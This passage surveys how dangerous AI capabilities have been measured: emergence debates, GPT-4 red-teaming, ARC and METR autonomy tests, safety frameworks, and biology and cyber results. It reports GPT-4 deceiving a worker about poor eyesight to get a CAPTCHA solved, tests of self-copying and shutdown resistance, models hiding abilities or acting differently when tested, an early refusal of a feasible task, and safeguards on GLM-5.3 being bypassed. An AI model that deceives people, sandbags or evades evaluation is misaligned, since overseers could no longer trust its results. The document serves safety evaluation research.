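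A model could also fail because of how it was prompted. In 2022, researchers found that large models solve many more multi-step problems when they write out the intermediate steps, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. According to Wei and colleagues, this beats ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ floating-point operations or more. A tester who tried it on a small model would have seen no benefit and might not have tried it on a large one. Other researchers then got GPT-3 to reason this way without any examples, by asking it to think step by step. This was about two years after OpenAI announced the model, although the company had since trained newer versions to follow instructions, which probably helped.

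*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* adds an example from image generation. Some time after the release of a model that relates images to text, users found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request produced much better pictures. Unreal Engine is software for making video-game graphics.

| Ability | Who found it | How | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising (GPT-2) | OpenAI's researchers | A prompt that imitates a web page | Before the announcement |
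| Arithmetic (GPT-3) | OpenAI's researchers | Solved sums in the prompt | Before the announcement |
| Better pictures (an image-and-text model) | Users | A phrase added to the request | After release |
| Step-by-step reasoning without examples (GPT-3) | Outside researchers | A request to think step by step | About two years after the announcement |

In the last two cases, outsiders found the ability after the developer had already released the model. None of the four abilities is dangerous, but an ability to plan a cyberattack could stay hidden in the same way. Test results were now informative only if the testers had elicited the model's abilities well.

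Training computation is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do. On 14 of the tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and another Google model did not, though both had more than twice as many parameters and used more training computation. Better training data may explain the difference. A regulator who exempted models trained with less computation than GPT-3 would have exempted the only one of the three that beat chance on these tasks.

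### Did abilities really appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They took their broader definition, in which a change in quantity produces a change in kind, from an essay by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. Many of their charts show performance staying flat as training computation increases, then rising steeply. On exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with thirty to fifty times as many did far better.

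If dangerous abilities appear suddenly as models grow, testing small models gives almost no warning about large ones. But Wei and colleagues noted that a test can make a series of small improvements look like a jump if it accepts only exactly correct answers. On six tasks, models assigned higher probability to the right answers as they grew, even at sizes where their scores had not yet improved.

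Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this doubt into a general argument in 2023. Suppose that a task has *L* steps, that the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and that the steps are independent. The chance of getting the whole task right is

P(success) = *p*ᴸ

The table uses *L* = 10 and assumes a test of 50 such tasks.

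| *p* for each step | Chance of completing the task | Expected successes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 17.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 29.9 |

The left-hand column rises steadily, while the others stay near zero and then rise sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. At *p* = 0.6, a tester with 50 tasks has about a 74% chance of seeing no successes, and would probably record that the model cannot do the task.

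Multiple-choice questions can also produce a jump in scores. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a wrong one 31%, it gets no marks. A slightly larger model that reverses these figures gets full marks, even though each probability has changed by only one percentage point.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in larger models when only exact answers counted. When the researchers instead counted the wrong digits in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing ways of scoring accounted for over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent, even though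 BIG-Bench often scored the same task in several ways. Schaeffer and colleagues also made an ability seem to appear suddenly in small image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

Later experiments found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models repeatedly during training and scored them by the probability they gave to the right answer. Performance on two sets of exam questions still began to improve only once the models' general prediction error had fallen below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. When asked to add longer numbers than they had practised on, the models fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers, even on a continuous score.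 A developer could therefore train two models in the same way and find the ability in only one of them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

For someone worried about danger, the whole-task score measures something real, because a burglar who can open only nine of the ten locks on a vault leaves with nothing. If *p*, the chance of completing each step of a ten-step task, rises from 0.8 to 0.95, a criminal who makes 100 attempts goes from about 11 successes to 60, even though each step improved smoothly. But if *p* rose by 0.05 a year, a tester who scored the steps would have had three years' notice. The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues therefore implies that measurement can give early warning, provided that testers give partial credit.

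Partial credit does not always help. Suppose a model performs nine of the ten steps with probability 0.99 and cannot do the tenth at all. Its average score per step is 0.89, and it never completes the task. If the next model learns the missing step equally well, the average rises only to 0.99, but the chance of completing the task rises from zero to about 0.90. To anticipate that jump, a tester would have to look at the steps separately and know which one was preventing completion.

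### Measurement joins the research lists

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by two of the 2016 authors and two colleagues, put dangerous abilities on a research agenda. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) finds that *Concrete Problems* concentrates on alignment and robustness, and that the 2021 paper adds monitoring and AI's wider effects on society. The 2021 paper treats "emergent hazardous capabilities" as a monitoring problem, alongside detecting hidden backdoors. GPT-3, released a year earlier, had learned arithmetic without anyone planning it, and this was one of the paper's main examples.

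It proposes that researchers maintain and keep extending a testbed to screen models for abilities such as running malicious code, producing illegal content or writing convincing falsehoods on any subject. They would also try to predict what a model can do from its parameters alone, which might reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Finally, they would plant hidden functions in models to see whether the screening finds them, because screening that has never found anything may be missing what is there.

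*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* warns that a model may learn to hide an ability. It cites an experiment in which simple digital organisms evolved to detect monitoring and "play dead" until it ended. If a test finds a hazardous ability, the paper calls for its removal, though a developer may struggle to tell whether the ability is gone or only hidden. The paper sets no level at which a developer should stop.

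### The tests of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the months between, the company and outside experts tested it for harmful abilities. The company had also tried to forecast some of its performance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula it used for prediction error:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *C* is the computation used in training, and *c* is the error that no amount of computation would remove. OpenAI estimated *a*, *b* and *c* from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The formula predicted GPT-4's error on unseen computer code with high accuracy.

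GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. The formula could not have predicted this improvement. OpenAI therefore also forecast how often GPT-4 would write correct solutions to a set of programming problems, and registered the forecasts before training ended. They were mostly accurate, but the method excludes the hardest problems because it requires every smaller model to solve a problem at least once in a large number of attempts. It cannot forecast a dangerous ability that no smaller model ever shows, because there are no results to extrapolate from. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and said it planned to register forecasts for more capabilities before training future models.

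To test GPT-4 on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI relied on red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. The experts put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its answers were often too vague to use. The comparison with search engines was a good idea because it measures what the model adds to what a criminal already has. But OpenAI did not say how large a time saving would have been unacceptable.

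OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was useful for drafting phishing emails but no better than existing tools at exploiting software flaws. That result probably depended on how hard the testers tried, as did the results of the buffer-overflow tests that Barnett and Thiergart describe.

The tests closest to the dangers described in the early agendas came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, another of the 2016 authors. OpenAI gave ARC's evaluation team early versions of GPT-4. The team connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself, then tested whether the model could make money, copy itself to other computers and protect itself from shutdown. In one exercise, the model got a worker from an online marketplace to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have poor eyesight.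 Overall, the model was ineffective at replicating on its own.

Less than nine years after Soares and Fallenstein wrote about future machines that could acquire hardware and create subagents, ARC was testing a commercial product for much the same abilities. The result was limited because ARC did not train the model further for the task and did not have the final version, which could take in longer texts and so might have done better. The team later called the work an informal pilot and said nobody should regard it as an audit.

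The same team followed with a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and cope with new obstacles. The team built four agents by connecting language models to tools, and gave them 12 tasks. The easiest included finding a password in a computer's files, and the hardest included a phishing attack on a particular person. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on others.

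This result is more useful than a single verdict of "ineffective". The tasks differ in difficulty, so the next model may complete a few more of them, and partial progress on the hard ones suggests that complete success may be coming. The argument about emergence was a reason to give this kind of partial credit. Kinniment and colleagues thought that further training of existing models could produce much more competent agents, even if the training wasn't aimed at replication. They also wrote that their tests could not rule out the ability in the next generation of models unless developers tested those models during training as well as afterwards.

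### From tests to commitments

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* appeared in May 2023, two months after GPT-4. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC, universities and policy institutes, and included Christiano and Clark, who was by then at Anthropic. The paper mainly adds to earlier work by discussing when to test and what to do with the results.

Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test smaller or earlier models before a large training run and try to forecast what the new model will be able to do, then test the new model at regular intervals during the run. If the results are worrying enough, the developer should delay or pause training, find the cause, and then change the method or train a weaker model. They advise companies not to promise customers or investors a model by a fixed date, and to have other work ready for the computers if a run stops. After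 training, the developer should release the model gradually and keep testing it, because users may discover new prompts, such as those that elicited step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3, and the developer may give the model new tools.

The proposal passes the four-part test. It names nine dangerous abilities, calls for tests of real models, and ties the results to decisions about training and release. It is weakest on the third part of the test because it defines the danger level as a profile of abilities "sufficient for extreme harm", without a score. It still meets that part because repeated testing during training, combined with forecasts from smaller models, tracks how close a model is to the danger level.

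Later that year, developers began to publish commitments of this kind, now called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and Chris Olah had co-founded in 2021, released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defines a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reaches the third level if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computation and every three months, and to pause if its safeguards were not ready for the level a model had reached. In the same month, Christiano's evaluation team, then called ARC Evals, described the basic components of such policies and argued that such policies could reduce catastrophic risks. The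 team soon left ARC and became METR, an independent non-profit.

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rates models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and would keep developing it only if it scored high or lower.

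Both frameworks pass the four-part test more clearly than the proposal by Shevlane and colleagues, because the companies set levels and committed to act on them. Two of the 2016 authors were at Anthropic when it did so, and a third had founded the group that helped shape the idea. Measurement, which their research agenda had omitted seven years earlier, was now the basis of company policy.

The frameworks also gave companies considerable discretion. Experts can disagree about whether a model would "substantially increase the risk", and the company that wants to sell the model chooses the tests, runs most of them and interprets the results. Anthropic had also not yet defined its fourth level in September 2023, and promised only to do so before it trained a model that reached the third.

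## What tests of biology, cyber and autonomy have shown since 2024

The frontier safety frameworks of 2023 tied test results to decisions about training and release, and developers have since had to make those decisions about real models. A test is useful as a warning only if it reveals an ability while there is still time to respond. By that standard, the tests have done better in biology than in autonomy and cyber, although nobody is sure what the biology tests measured and the autonomy and cyber results are much clearer.

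### Autonomy and the time horizon

A model that copies itself to other computers or runs a long cyberattack has to carry out many steps without help. METR, the non-profit that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4 for such abilities, now measures how long a job a model can finish alone. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method:

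1. Collect tasks. They used 170, mostly in software, from picking out a certain type of file by its name (three seconds) to making a program for testing trades run 30 times faster (eight hours).
2. Time skilled people on them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
3. Run each model about eight times on every task and record how often it succeeds.
4. Fit a curve relating success to task length, and find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is its time horizon.

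The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability is therefore a quarter of its horizon at 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

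The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the model spends on it, since models usually finish much faster than people. It also averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Between them the horizon had doubled about every seven months. If growth continues at a steady rate,

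H(*t*) = H₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where H₀ is the horizon today, *t* is now the time that has passed, and *d* is the doubling time. Starting from one hour with *d* = 7 months, the horizon is two hours after 7 months, four after 14 and eight after 21. A mistake in the starting level matters less than one might think. If every horizon were ten times too long, the forecast would be off by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years.

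A mistake in the doubling time matters much more, and METR has revised its estimate. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that METR's update of 20 November put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of recent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week.

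| Doubling time | Horizon 21 months after it stood at one hour |
|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to early 2025) | 8 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023, as revised in January 2026) | About 30 hours |
| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | About 57 hours |

Outside checks have supported the growth rate more than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, allows for uncertainty in the human completion times and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that the time a task takes humans is generally a good guide to how hard it is for AI, though the relationship is irregular between 2 and 30 minutes.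 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) finds similar exponential trends in other fields, such as self-driving and operating a computer, but with very different horizons.

The measurements showed early that models could do steadily longer work, but people who relied on the long-run trend underestimated progress. At seven months per doubling, o3's 110-minute horizon would have grown to about 12 hours by November 2026, less than a third of a 40-hour week. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, allowed for faster growth and predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. Kwa and colleagues had expected a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from a working week to a working month takes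 about two more doublings, which at the latest rate would take until mid-2027.

METR's chart also doesn't mark where danger begins. Many researchers worry about AI that speeds up AI research, because it could shorten the time available for dealing with every other danger. METR tried to assess this directly, from inside a developer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If so, the speed-up had already begun when the assessment came out. The public cannot judge the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative to avoid helping competitors, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

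### Biology and the difficulty of ruling an ability out

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards of its third safety level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. Anthropic's system card for the model describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%.

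*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had done so for every earlier model. Anthropic had not concluded that the model had crossed it, but added filters that block dangerous biological questions and answers, and tighter security to stop anyone from stealing the model.

The same trial result can lead to different decisions, depending on where the burden of proof lies. In an invented example, a developer decides that a model would be dangerous if it tripled novices' scores. A trial with ten people in each group finds that it multiplies them by 2.5, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.5. A developer that waits for proof of danger would release the model as usual, while one that requires proof of safety would add safeguards. A larger trial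 would narrow the range, but the developer might well have a stronger model by the time it ended.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, its level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the system could do this and was acting as a precaution.

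In February 2025, OpenAI reported that several biology tests put its models on the cusp of the High level, which it applied five months later. The same month, Anthropic warned with the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next model might well need the third level's safeguards, which it did three months later. Both companies had the safeguards ready at launch. A developer whose warning level required clear proof of danger would have had no reason to prepare them.

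It is less certain that the tests found a real danger. Many of them measured knowledge, and the models scored very well. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), expert virologists correctly answered 22% of difficult laboratory questions in their own specialities, while o3 correctly answered 44%. But people who know what to do in a laboratory may still be unable to do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted the laboratory steps involved in building a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

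That is four people against five, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The models in the trial are also now more than a year old. The result gives good reason to doubt that a model that scores well on a written test can make a novice dangerous, but it is too weak to justify removing the safeguards.

Those safeguards also cover only the models of companies that choose to apply them. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and cyber tasks. It refused none of the biology tasks that could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

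### Cyber: the attack on HAWK

Web browsers use digital signatures to check that a site is genuine. HAWK, a signature scheme developed by an international team (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026), was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge. Experts had reviewed it for two years when Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected users, had found a much faster attack than those already known.

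HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Given two descriptions of the same grid, an attacker has to work out how to turn one into the other. Mathematicians had already proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry, a way of moving the grid onto itself, but nobody knew whether this could be done for HAWK's grid. The model found such a symmetry, and according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) this cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but keys would have to double in length to be as secure as HAWK's designers intended, which removes much of the scheme's appeal.

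The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattices and mostly gave advice on organisation, such as how to keep track of ideas.

Earlier tests had not predicted the attack on HAWK. In 2023, OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools at exploiting software flaws, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview could find and exploit such flaws by itself. That was a clear sign of growing cyber ability, but those flaws were programmers' mistakes, while HAWK's weakness was in the mathematics. Anthropic writes that a year before the discovery, language models could not break the most basic ciphers. Someone who tested them on ciphers in mid-2025 would have recorded a zero and had little reason to expect an original attack within a year. Anthropic and its academic partners released a code-breaking benchmark, CryptanalysisBench,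 together with the result, so the first major success in this area came before there was a standard test for it.

A tester who accepted Claude's first answer would have missed a second result. Anthropic also asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude at first declined to try, saying nobody could improve on such well-studied work. A researcher told it that models tend to give up because they think the task is impossible, and Claude rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. After several more messages of encouragement and about three days of work, it had the main idea for an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, considers the AES and HAWK results very different in quality.

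The discovery still came before the ability mattered, because nobody was using the HAWK signature scheme yet. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and that they withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement. The same discovery about a signature scheme already in millions of browsers would have made replacing it urgent.

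### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it expected other models to acquire the same skill at building cyberattacks. It gave trusted defenders early access, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Their head start depended largely on how soon open-weight models gained that skill, because anyone can download, modify and run those models without the developer's controls.

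*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Counting from April 2026, a defender would have expected an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. For two newer models, including GLM-5.2, AISI measured a lag of only 4 to 7 months, which would bring the dates forward to between August and November 2026.

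Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that the model is also strong at building complete attacks without help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Defenders relying on the older measurements would have been off by at least two months, while the newer measurements were about right.

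*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. Those were the models of January or February, so GLM-5.3 had probably not quite caught up with Mythos Preview. The gap seems to be wider in cyber than in general ability, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months.

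GLM-5.3 is less capable than the best model but could still be useful to a criminal. Mozilla publishes the code that repairs a flaw in its Firefox browser some time before the repair reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such repairs to the flaws and built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen saved passwords from a user who only loaded a malicious page. Tests gave some months of warning, and Mozilla and other developers can shorten the delay before repairs reach users, but they have to do it faster than the models improve.

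### Saturated tests and real work

A test stops being informative when models pass nearly all of it. If one model completes 30 of the 31 longest tasks and another completes all 31, the difference may be luck, and neither result shows how much longer the tasks could get before the model failed. METR's tests had reached this point by May 2026, when METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the true value could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others would take them.

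Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add longer and more open-ended tasks, which again leave models some room to score higher. When models had to design evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and it is not clear how much of the improvement carries over to work that a computer can't check.

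Epoch AI also found a gap between benchmark scores and performance at real work when it gave six models tasks from its staff's regular work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index of benchmarks. In October the leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had averaged 65% on similar tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reports that score, suggests several reasons for the gap: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, their designers often compare models with older models instead of with people, and developers sometimes train for the test.

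Scores are lower still on paid freelance work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of real projects, in fields such as architecture and animation, at least as well as a professional. The best model scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. These results can support both concern about the trend and scepticism of the hype.

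*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to question time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, these horizons were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may arise because METR's horizons mostly use the times of outsiders, who can be much slower than people who know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI used its own employees' times, this difference could account for much of the factor of 33, leaving a factor of roughly two to seven. That is still a large discrepancy, and Naam is right that nobody should read a week-long horizon as a week of an employee's work.

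This evidence is less comforting about misuse. An employer needs a model that does the whole job well nearly every time, whereas Anthropic's researcher needed one good idea about HAWK and had a computer to check it. Most cyberattacks resemble the HAWK case, because the attacker finds out at once whether they worked.

Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

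### Who has to test, and the case against thresholds

Some of this testing is now required by law. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and to document the results. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has reached a threshold for catastrophic risk, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new model. Neither law sets a score at which a developer has to stop.

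The companies' policies have moved in different directions. In November 2026 OpenAI described new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. Anthropic had loosened its central promise in February, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the unconditional commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. One reason it gave was that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its policy still provides for regular published reports on risk.

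Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) to make much of this compulsory. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and the government could block dangerous training runs. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would help testers, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single time horizon, and two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month making sure that the AES attack was correct.

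David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The criticism has some merit, because a large company can afford evaluators more easily than a small one. But a law can exempt small developers, as California's does.

A more damaging criticism is that a threshold binds only the developers who accept it. Two months before GLM-5.3 came out, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that strong cyber abilities could no longer be kept from malicious users, so organisations should prepare for attacks. Events have largely supported this. But preparation takes time, and the defenders who searched for those 10,000 vulnerabilities had time because Anthropic had tested its model and held it back. Uren's argument is strongest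 against policies that treat restricted access as a lasting solution.

The biology results best support the criticism that capability thresholds are ambiguous. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted without knowing whether their models had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic weakened its commitment partly because thresholds had proved unclear. When nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the decision is left to the company's judgement, which the threshold was meant to avoid. A threshold is easier to apply if it is set lower, at the point where a test can no longer rule out the danger. But this means adding safeguards to some models that don't need them, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to stop doing so.
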